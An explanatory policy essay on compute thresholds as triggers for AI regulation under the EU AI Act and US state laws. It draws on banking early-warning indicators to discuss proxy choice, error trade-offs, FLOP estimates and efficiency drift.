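# Measurable Proxies as Triggers for AI Regulation: Compute, Spending and Countercyclical Rules

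## Why regulators use measurable proxies for risk

Regulation by proxy means attaching a legal duty to something officials can measure because they cannot measure the risk itself. Bank supervisors have done this for years. Under Basel III, the international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, they track how far lending has outgrown the economy. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis's *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* discusses how that gap guides decisions to make banks build up extra capital. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. A high value on either measure does not mean harm will follow, since a country can borrow heavily without a banking crisis and a company can train an enormous model that never harms anybody.

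The AI Act measures training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is roughly a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 5,300 chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips in a real training run fall short of their rated speed.

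### Why nobody can read the risk directly

In some industries, regulators limit the risk itself, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of plant operation. Koessler and her co-authors want AI companies to work towards similar limits, but they advise against basing any decision on risk estimates alone yet.

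Regulators use proxies mostly because they lack the evidence to estimate risk directly. There are few past incidents to count, so estimates depend on modelling and expert judgement. The events that matter most are rare and very large, and the risk of such events is hard to estimate in any field. Engineers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies and governments. A company knows what its model can do and how customers use it, while a government knows more about who might want to misuse the model and where society is vulnerable.

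Banking has a much longer record, but it also has few crises to study, though the problem is milder. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012), the draft of a working paper that appeared as *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), covers 25 crises in 27 economies from the early 1980s onwards, or less than one per country in about three decades. A supervisor who looked only at her own country would have almost no crises to learn from.

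Much of the hazard also lies outside the model. How dangerous a model is depends on how many people want to do harm with it, how competent they are, how well prepared everyone else is and how the developer releases it. A model has the same training compute whether the developer offers it through a monitored service or as a free download, but the risks may be quite different.

Regulators also need a measure that is available in time to act on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group advising on the state's AI policy, uses "determination time" to mean the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test a finished model only after training, and nobody can observe the effects on the public until the model is in use. If lawmakers want a company to guard a model against theft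 during training, they cannot base that duty on a number that becomes available a year later. Measured harm would be the most accurate guide to risk, but for a catastrophe it comes too late to be useful.

### Hazard, proxy, threshold, action

Debates about AI thresholds tend to confuse four things. The hazard is the harm that lawmakers want to prevent. The proxy is the measurable quantity they use in its place. The action is what happens when the proxy reaches a set value, called the threshold. A trigger is a threshold together with its action.

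*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds the value under more scrutiny. This definition combines the proxy, the threshold and the action, which are easily conflated. Heim and Koessler separate them by asking policymakers five questions: which risks to address, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value to set, and what requirements to impose.

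Separating these parts matters because an objection to one needs a different answer from an objection to another. If someone thinks 10^25 operations is too low, a regulator can respond by changing the threshold. Changing the threshold won't help if the complaint is that counting operations reveals nothing about danger, because that is an objection to the proxy itself. A developer who finds the paperwork excessive objects to the action, and might accept the same threshold with a shorter form. A sceptic who considers AI catastrophes fanciful rejects the hazard, so changing the proxy, threshold or action won't answer the objection.

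Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds that researchers disagree about compute thresholds. Some favour them if regulators implement them well, others would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. Part of this disagreement seems smaller once we specify what crossing a threshold should trigger.

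Bommasani also points out that the same measurement can serve as a trigger for regulation or as a requirement that regulation imposes. CyBench, for example, tests how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. A law could use the score as a proxy, requiring protective measures from any developer whose agents score highly. It could instead require developers of such agents to run CyBench and report the result, but it would then need some other criterion to determine which developers must do so.

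### Filters, brakes and buffers

What a proxy has to be good at depends on the action behind the line. Three kinds of action recur in this field.

Regulators can use a measurable proxy as a filter to decide which companies to scrutinize. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess the systemic risks it creates. A platform doesn't become dangerous just by reaching that threshold.

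A measurable proxy can act as a brake, restricting an activity when a measurement passes a set limit. US law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and a manufacturer cannot avoid the limit by arguing that its toy is otherwise harmless. A fixed limit is reasonable for lead because laboratories can measure something very close to the cause of the harm.

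When supervisors raise the countercyclical capital buffer requirement, banks keep lending but must fund themselves with more of their owners' money, which can absorb losses later.

A weak proxy may be good enough for a filter because somebody takes a second look at the models it catches. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the developer runs some tests, files a report and carries on. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting technically competent regulators grant exemptions quickly. With a brake, there is no second look, or it comes after the company has lost months, so an error in the proxy directly affects the outcome.

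Heim and Koessler suggest as a rule of thumb that cruder proxies should carry cheaper and less final requirements. They allow an exception for thresholds so high that they cover only a handful of rich companies, such as a duty on the largest providers of computing power to check who their customers are. Koessler and colleagues argue more categorically that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. They would base that decision on tests of what the model can do and, one day, on estimates of the risk.

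The second look corrects false alarms but misses hazardous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them. This is the strongest reason to doubt a filter based on a single number. The AI Act partly addresses the problem. The European Commission can designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models below the compute threshold.

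A false alarm about a banking crisis burdens banks with the expense of extra capital for a while, but the supervisor can reverse the increase. Building a capital buffer takes time because banks have a year to comply, the data arrive late, and officials like to watch a trend before they act. Drehmann and Juselius therefore want a signal at least a year before a crisis, but no more than about five years before, because a warning in the middle of a popular boom draws criticism and loses force. They also want the signal to be steady, since supervisors raise requirements gradually and an indicator that flips on and off every few quarters is little help to them. A filter on training compute hardly has this last problem, because the number of operations used to train a finished model does not fall.

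### What makes a good proxy

Five tests for a good proxy recur under various names. It should track the hazard, officials or companies should be able to measure it cheaply and know its value early, outsiders should be able to verify it, and the people subject to the rule should not be able to manipulate it without giving something up. Heim and Koessler add that a proxy should track cost, so that the burden falls on developers who can bear it. This test concerns fairness and administration more than danger, but it explains much of compute's political appeal.

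No known quantity passes all five tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts the candidates into four families, based on whether they describe the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself or its impact. Testing one example from each family gives a rough comparison.

| Quantity | When it is known | Who can check it | Link to the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's headcount | At any time | Anyone with the payroll | Weak: small firms can build influential models |
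| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Whoever runs or monitors the data centre | Indirect: it ignores how people use the model |
| Results of risk tests | After training | Outside testers with access to the model | Closer, if the tests are sound |
| Number of users | After release | Hard for anyone if the model is a free download | Close for harms that grow with use |

Proxies lower in the table are generally more closely linked to the hazard, but the information becomes available later. This is the main conflict, and it would remain even if the technology changed, because danger depends on what a model can do and what people do with it, and those are the last facts to emerge.

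Heim and Koessler and the California report disagree about how easily outsiders can verify compute. Heim and Koessler consider it easier to verify than capabilities, because a company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model, whereas checking capabilities may require access to trade secrets. The California report notes that outsiders can rerun a risk test, while checking compute may require someone to monitor the machines. Which is easier to verify depends on who is checking, since a cloud provider is well placed to check compute use and a testing institute with access to the model is well placed to check test scores.

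It matters that someone other than the firm can check whether a rule covers it. Earlier AI policy in New York let firms decide this for themselves. *The California Report* cites research on the resulting "null compliance", in which so many firms concluded they were not covered that the policy risked having no effect.

Manipulation pulls against accuracy as well. A developer with a given training method cannot cut its compute without ending up with a weaker model, so evading the line has a real cost. A score on a particular test is closer to the hazard, but the developer may be able to adjust it and leave the model about as capable as before. (Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law: a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control.)

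A rule can also define its target directly, without a proxy. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. Unlike a fixed number of operations, this definition changes as the technology advances. But a developer planning its next model cannot be sure whether the definition will cover it, since that depends partly on what competitors release. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect proxy is often easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for companies, which helps explain the popularity of compute, revenue and spending in actual rules.

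### Misses and false alarms

Every threshold on an imperfect proxy produces two kinds of error: misses, which are hazardous cases it leaves out, and false alarms, which are harmless cases it includes. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how the two trade off.

Suppose there are 100 models, of which 5 are hazardous, and nobody knows which. A threshold flags 20 of them.

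| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 79 | 80 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The line catches 4 of the 5 hazardous models, a hit rate of 80%, and flags 16 of the 95 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of about 17%. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, judges early warning indicators (EWIs) partly by their noise-to-signal ratio (*Evaluating EWIs*, 2018). This is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, here 0.168 / 0.80, or about 0.21. A perfect indicator would have a ratio of 0. Flagging models by coin toss would give a ratio of about 1, because the coin would flag about half of each group.

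Only 4 of the 20 flagged models (20%) are hazardous, even though 0.21 looks respectable, because hazardous models are rare. Before flagging, the odds that a model was hazardous were 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by 1/0.21, or about 4.75, which raises them to 1 to 4. If only 1 model in 100 were hazardous and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than 5% of flagged models would be hazardous. Regulators of rare catastrophes should therefore expect most of the models they flag to be harmless, even when the proxy is decent.

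Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a threshold captures 20 models, including 4 of the dangerous ones. Whether its errors are tolerable depends on what the regulator does with the captured models. Examiners can review those 20 instead of all 100 and still reach 4 of the 5 dangerous models, but halting all 20 would stop 16 harmless models in order to stop 4 dangerous ones.

The next table adds a higher and a lower threshold that the regulator could choose, again with invented results. The last three columns give the total harm from all errors if a miss does 5, 20 or 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, which counts as one unit.

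| Threshold | Hazardous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Noise-to-signal ratio | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 of 5 | 4 of 95 | 0.07 | **14** | 44 | 204 |
| Middle | 4 of 5 | 16 of 95 | 0.21 | 21 | **36** | 116 |
| Low | 5 of 5 | 45 of 95 | 0.47 | 45 | 45 | **45** |

If a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the high line does the least total harm. At 20 times, the middle line is best, and at 100 times the regulator should use the low line and accept 45 false alarms to catch the last hazardous model. The best choice changes from the high line to the middle line at 12 times, and from the middle to the low line at 29. The columns use the same models and proxy and differ only in how bad a miss is assumed to be.

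Drehmann and Juselius derive the general rule for bank supervisors. Let p be the probability of a crisis, C its cost, R the cost of the regulation, and e the share of the crisis cost that the regulation averts. The supervisor should keep lowering the line for as long as

(gain in hit rate) / (rise in false-alarm rate) > [(1 − p) / p] × [R / (eC − R)].

The left side is the increase in the hit rate divided by the increase in the false-alarm rate when the line is lowered slightly. The right side is the ratio this must exceed for lowering the line to be worthwhile. It rises when crises are rare or regulation is expensive, and falls when crises are costly and the regulation works. In the invented example, p is 0.05, so the first factor on the right is 19. Moving from the middle line to the low one raises the hit rate by 0.20 and the false-alarm rate by 0.305. The move is therefore worthwhile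 when eC − R, the net saving from a hit, is more than 29 times R, which is the same switching point as before.

If a proxy contains no information, any change in the line raises both rates equally, so the left side of the rule is always 1 and the position of the line doesn't matter. The supervisor should then always act if R is less than p × e × C, and never act otherwise. Always acting amounts to a permanent minimum requirement for everyone. By the same logic, a critic who regards training compute as pure noise has to propose a better proxy or choose between duties for all developers and duties for none.

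Heim and Koessler's advice that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, other things being equal, follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm when the rule only requires a report. If a ban would burden a harmless developer ten times as much as the report, the ratio falls to 10, and the best threshold in the table moves from low to high, provided the report and the ban avert the same harm. Actual rules have not followed this pattern. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's but imposed lighter duties. The two choices are consistent only if the US and the EU weighed misses differently or expected different things of their rules.

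Nobody knows how much harm misses and false alarms really do, in banking or in AI. Drehmann and Juselius cite simulations in which realistic values were consistent with almost any preference, from caring only about misses to caring only about false alarms. BIS avoids this problem by picking the line with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that catch at least two thirds of crises. Without that condition, the ratio would always favour the high line in the invented table, however terrible a miss might be. The high line catches only 60% of the hazardous models, so the condition rules it out and the middle line is chosen. BIS's *What do EWIs tell us?* describes two lines that the bank draws on the same indicator in its regular monitoring. The red line had to catch two thirds of past crises, and the lower, amber line had to catch 90%. On the invented figures, amber would be the low line.

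The evidence for such a threshold can be thin, as in Britain, where the data cover only two banking crises, in 1991 and 2007. A threshold of 9 percentage points on the gap between credit and its long-run trend signals both, with some false alarms. A threshold above 11.5 points misses the 2007 crisis, cutting the hit rate to 50%, and one below 9 only adds false alarms. With two crises, the hit rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so a single event determines which threshold is best. Giese, Andersen and colleagues find that the gap gave advance signals of past British banking distress, but they warn that this does not guarantee future success and look for complementary indicators.

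AI regulators have too few catastrophes to estimate how a measure such as compute relates to harm, but they could see which models a given threshold would cover. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, a threshold of 10^25 operations covered a handful of existing models, and a threshold of 10^26 covered none that any company had officially reported.

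## Training compute as a measure of risk

Lawmakers had no record of AI catastrophes from which to derive either threshold, so the case for both rests on a chain of inference that Heim and Koessler set out. Training compute correlates with how accurately a model predicts, accuracy correlates with what the model can do, and capability correlates with risk. Because all three correlations are imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The argument's fourth premise is that a developer can count operations before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model.

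The weakest link in the chain from compute to risk limits how well compute can predict risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the correlation is 0.95 between compute and accuracy, 0.8 between accuracy and capability, and 0.4 between capability and risk. If the relationships are linear and each quantity acts only on the next, the correlation between compute and risk is the product of the three, about 0.30. Raising the first correlation to 1 would increase the product only to 0.32, yet researchers have studied that first link most closely.

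### Compute and prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) over and over, and its loss measures how wrong those predictions are. When researchers train models on increasing amounts of compute and plot the loss of each, the points lie close to a smooth curve called a scaling law. In simplified form,

loss = floor + a × C^(−b).

Here C is training compute, the floor is the error that no amount of training removes, and researchers estimate a and b from models they have already trained. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the removable error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving that error would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Developers can use such a curve to predict how much additional compute will reduce the error.

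This premise has the best evidence. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) that a curve fitted to OpenAI's smaller models accurately predicted the final loss of the much larger GPT-4. That is a harder test than fitting a curve to known results.

The curve describes what developers get when they enlarge the model and its training data together. Enlarging only one brings diminishing returns, so a developer could spend 10^26 operations on a badly proportioned model and get less improvement than the curve predicts. Data may also run short. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, though synthetic text and private data could postpone that. Each curve also applies to a particular way of training, and efficiency gains shift it so that fewer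 operations produce the same loss.

### Prediction error and capability

Regulators care whether a model can write working malware or guide somebody through a laboratory procedure, and loss doesn't measure either. On average, models with lower loss do better on practical tests. Pistillo and colleagues show scores rising with compute on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. But individual skills vary a lot around that average. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

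Researchers disagree about what such jumps mean. Some argue that they come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so the test score jumps even though the underlying skill improves gradually. Others reply that all-or-nothing outcomes are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Both sides can be right. Someone who knows which gradual measure to watch may be able to predict a jump, but a regulator worried about a skill that no model has yet shown usually won't know which measure that is.

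Heim and Koessler cite tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of these tasks performance improved again with further scaling.

A bigger difficulty is that developers can improve a model after pre-training, the main training run, by fine-tuning it on selected examples, teaching it to use tools or finding better ways of prompting it. Heim and Koessler estimate that such improvements can be equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate 5 to 30 times. The European and American thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, so two models with identical pre-training compute could differ in capability as much as one would expect of models at the two thresholds. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators allow for this by setting the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would, though they doubt that post-training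 improvements will let a model skip several generations of scaling.

The second link therefore holds for broad capability but is unreliable for any particular skill. This makes it much better suited to a rule requiring comprehensive testing of the largest models than to a rule about one specific danger.

### Capability and harm

The third premise, that wider capability raises potential harm, is the least tested. Heim and Koessler argue for it on the grounds that a more capable model can help with more dangerous misuse, or do more damage if it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. They add that people will use it more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures will affect more of them.

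Heim and Koessler note in a footnote that some kinds of failure should become rarer as models become more capable, because such models may be more accurate and harder to trick into ignoring their safeguards. They say that nobody has the data to tell whether this outweighs the added risks of greater capability. The balance also depends on how people use the model. In cybersecurity, the same skill can help an intruder find a flaw and help the owner repair it first.

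Some dangerous models need very little compute. Researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents and new compounds it predicted would be at least as deadly. For this reason, the 2023 US executive order set a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler are unsure that even this threshold makes sense. Specialized biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a low threshold would cover many laboratories, and data quality seems to matter more for these tools than the number of operations.

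The premise that risk rises with training compute is hard to test. Researchers can train a series of models and measure the loss of each, or give each the same exam, but they cannot release each one to measure the harm it causes. Defenders of compute thresholds justify them as a precaution. According to Heim and Koessler, regulators act because large models might be dangerous, without being sure that they are. I think that is a fair basis for asking a company to run tests.

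### Counting the operations

The fourth premise is the easiest to check, because it comes down to arithmetic. In a dense language model, every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes part in processing every token. The standard estimate for such a model is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

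Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released later that year, is not dense. It sends each token through only part of the network, so the formula needs the parameters active for each token, of which there are 37 billion. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

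6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Compared with 10^25 | 3.8 times the line | About a third of the line |
| Compared with 10^26 | 38% of the line | About 3% of the line |
| Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | 4.1 trillion | 45 trillion |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below the American one, and DeepSeek-V3 is below both. Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters in the formula would wrongly give about 6 × 10^25, well over the European threshold.

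As the last row shows, a developer can tell before training ends whether a model will cross a compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B passed 10^25 operations about a quarter of the way through its training data, and Meta could have worked that out before starting. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives this early warning as the reason governments use compute instead of capabilities.

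The industry has no standard method for deciding which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler argue for counting only pre-training, because scaling laws describe that stage and fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. The highest figure they know of is 14%, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training. The AI Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

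Adding 14% would bring Llama to 4.3 × 10^25 and DeepSeek-V3 to 3.7 × 10^24, which would not move either model to the other side of the threshold. But those percentages date from 2024, and the definition could decide whether the law applies to a developer that uses a lot of compute in the later stages of training.

### The lines in law

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. It therefore presumes that compute indicates capability, and counts high capability as systemic risk by definition.

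A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or it learns that the model will. It then has to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers of general-purpose models below the threshold also have documentation and copyright duties.

The provider can contest the classification under Article 52, but it bears the burden of proof. Heim and Koessler describe this as showing that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes it slightly differently, as showing that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. The second would be much easier to document, because a provider can compare test scores. Proving that a highly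 capable model is harmless requires evidence about how capability relates to harm, which has been tested less than how compute relates to capability. A provider that succeeds can drop the extra evaluations and any security measures it took as a precaution.

The 2023 US executive order set its main threshold at 10^26 operations and mostly imposed reporting requirements. Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order didn't itself require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler expected that few companies would want to report having done none.

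President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted its compute threshold later that year, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. In Illinois, the developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger. Only developers that also exceed a revenue threshold must publish safety frameworks and undergo annual independent audits.

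These laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, which in practice means every major developer. They treat the operation count as a definition, not as a presumption that a developer above the threshold could rebut.

Federal policy has been less consistent. A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives uses the same 10^26 threshold. A recent executive order from the Trump administration sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but gives no figure, leaving the matter to the director of the National Security Agency.

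### Where the figures came from

Both thresholds date from 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. Outsiders estimate that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

Pistillo and colleagues trace several of the proposals behind these compute thresholds. In April 2023 Jason Matheny of RAND, a US research institute, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that companies report training runs of 10^27 operations. His colleague Jeff Alstott proposed 10^26 in testimony the same year, and the White House adopted that figure in October. Press reports suggest that European negotiators may have started with a figure above 10^26 and then lowered it.

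Heim and Koessler explain the tenfold difference between the US and EU thresholds by the models each was meant to cover. The US order was aimed at models beyond the most advanced of the day, where unfamiliar dangers seemed most likely to appear first. The EU also wanted to include the most advanced existing models, some of which had arguably begun to show warning signs. The compute used for notable models grows about fourfold a year, so a tenfold difference amounts to roughly 20 months of growth, and the choice between the thresholds was largely about how soon regulation should start.

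The Center for Data Innovation says that these definitions have "no strong technical basis". That is right if it means that nobody has shown danger to begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and Heim and Koessler concede that the risk at any given level of compute is highly uncertain. Lawmakers did have a reason to set the thresholds near the compute used to train the best models of 2023, but it was specific to those models and weakens as models change.

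No model had passed the 10^26 threshold when the White House set it. According to the Center, the first to do so was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The Center cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but say they miss the point. Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* responds to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. He had vetoed an earlier state bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations and questioned whether computation was a better basis for regulation than a system's actual risks. The essay agrees that actual risks should decide what a company may release, but argues that identifying those risks takes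 expensive tests and somebody has to decide which models to test.

The essay proposes two stages. Developers would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the government would restrict only the models whose results justify it. The essay suggests setting the first threshold between GPT-4 and its successor. If tests at that level found nothing alarming, regulators could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. The proposal covers dangers that models don't yet pose but might soon, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and the essay predicts that these will appear first in the models with the most compute. It doesn't recommend compute thresholds for racial bias or fake sexual images, which small models can also produce.

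Without a compute threshold, Transformer argues, every new model would need the full set of tests, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. Transformer acknowledges that universal testing might catch some dangerous models that a threshold would miss, but it would also require thousands of evaluations of models that nobody had reason to suspect.

Heim and Koessler want the filter to do two jobs: to show regulators what is coming, and to make companies spend enough on understanding their own models. They compare it to the way the US Environmental Protection Agency screens polluted sites, where a concentration above a set level leads to a fuller study of the risk. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, likewise treat the line as a trigger for further scrutiny and never as an end in itself. (Heim is an author of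 both papers, so their agreement counts for less than it might seem to.)

On this view, compute should never determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. But Heim and Koessler allow some precautions based on compute alone, such as protecting a model against theft during training, provided the company can relax them if the model turns out to be harmless.

The defence of the compute threshold as a filter fitted the US order well, because the order mainly required reports. It fits the AI Act less well, because crossing the Act's threshold brings a duty to mitigate risks as well as to study them. Heim and Koessler reply that the codes of practice under the Act can tie particular measures to test results, which would make the threshold a filter again. Whether it works as one depends on how the codes are written and applied.

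Whether a compute threshold keeps its promise to spare small developers also depends on how high it is set. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. Their estimate used an optimistic assumption about rental prices and left out staff and earlier experiments. A well-funded start-up could afford $7 million, but far fewer could afford $70 million, though that figure falls as chips improve. Transformer's version of the promise assumes that the threshold rises over time, but the state laws have so far kept theirs at 10^26.

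### When only the developer knows

To use the formula, an outsider needs a model's parameter count and number of training tokens. Meta and DeepSeek published both. Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, often publish neither, and outsiders have no good estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. According to Mondaq's briefing, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that. Epoch AI's projections have the same problem.

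The usual reply is that a regulator can demand the compute figure from the developer instead of estimating it. The developer knows the figure because it planned and paid for the training run, and the AI Act already requires providers to report when they exceed its compute threshold. A cloud company can help verify the figure, since it bills customers by the chip-hour. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^26 operations come to about 39 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, or 54,000 chips running for a month, so a cloud company would notice a customer of that size.

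How much computing a developer has done is harder to check when it owns its data centres, because no outside supplier has billing records. Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals for chips that could verify the amount. They also warn that a threshold is useless if the regulator can't find out who has crossed it.

If developers reported training compute confidentially, regulators would have the figures they need, but independent researchers would not. Researchers established the link between compute and capability by comparing models whose compute they knew or could estimate. Without figures for the newest models, independent researchers can't tell whether that link still holds.

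## Why training compute stops matching risk

Even if a regulator received every developer's compute figures in confidence, the figures would become a less accurate measure of risk over time, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. This kind of change in the relation between a proxy and risk is called drift. It would happen even if there were no regulation to evade, because developers adopt better training methods to save money.

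### Less compute for the same capability

Developers can get the same capability from fewer operations by removing duplicates from the training data, choosing better data or redesigning the network. If such improvements divide the compute needed by g each year, then matching a model that somebody trained t years ago with C operations takes

C / g^t.

Researchers disagree widely about g. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite a range of roughly 2 to 6. The table shows what these rates would mean for a developer who wants to match, three years later, a model trained with 10^25 operations. The last column scales down the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for 10^25 operations in 2024, without adjusting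 for any later fall in chip prices.

| Yearly reduction factor (g) | Operations needed after three years | Chip cost at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $880,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $260,000 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 | $32,000 |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^21 | $1,700 |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 | $32 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figure of about 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied how much compute a language model needs to reach a given prediction error. The figures of 16 to 60 come from Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He estimated catch-up progress, which is how quickly followers reduce the compute needed to do something a leading model can already do. Followers may improve much faster than leaders because they can copy published methods and train on text generated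 by stronger models.

The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a regulator who worries that a known danger will spread. But a factor of 60 a year probably can't last three years for any one level of capability. If it did, $32 of computing could reproduce a model that cost $7 million three years earlier, which is hard to believe.

Two models already discussed allow a rough check. DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, but training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, compared with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. That is a 6.4-fold reduction in the 21 months between their releases, or about 2.9-fold a year. The compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen somewhat faster, since DeepSeek-V3 outperformed it, but one pair of models is weak evidence about the industry.

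*The Closing Window* argues that, at any of these rates, governments that want to stop dangerous training runs will have to keep lowering the threshold, and developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

### Capability added after pre-training

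Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it use more inference compute on each question, meaning the computation a model uses when it runs. The model can reason at greater length before it answers, or make many separate attempts and choose the best.

Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The user still has to recognize the successful attempt. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, as with a program that either runs or fails, but much harder with an essay or a medical diagnosis. Additional inference compute also brings diminishing returns. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a pattern that others had observed, in which accuracy rises by roughly equal steps each time inference compute is multiplied by the same factor.

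Game-playing programs showed the effect before language models did. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, played far better when it searched through possible moves than when it relied on its trained network alone, although its training compute was the same in both cases.

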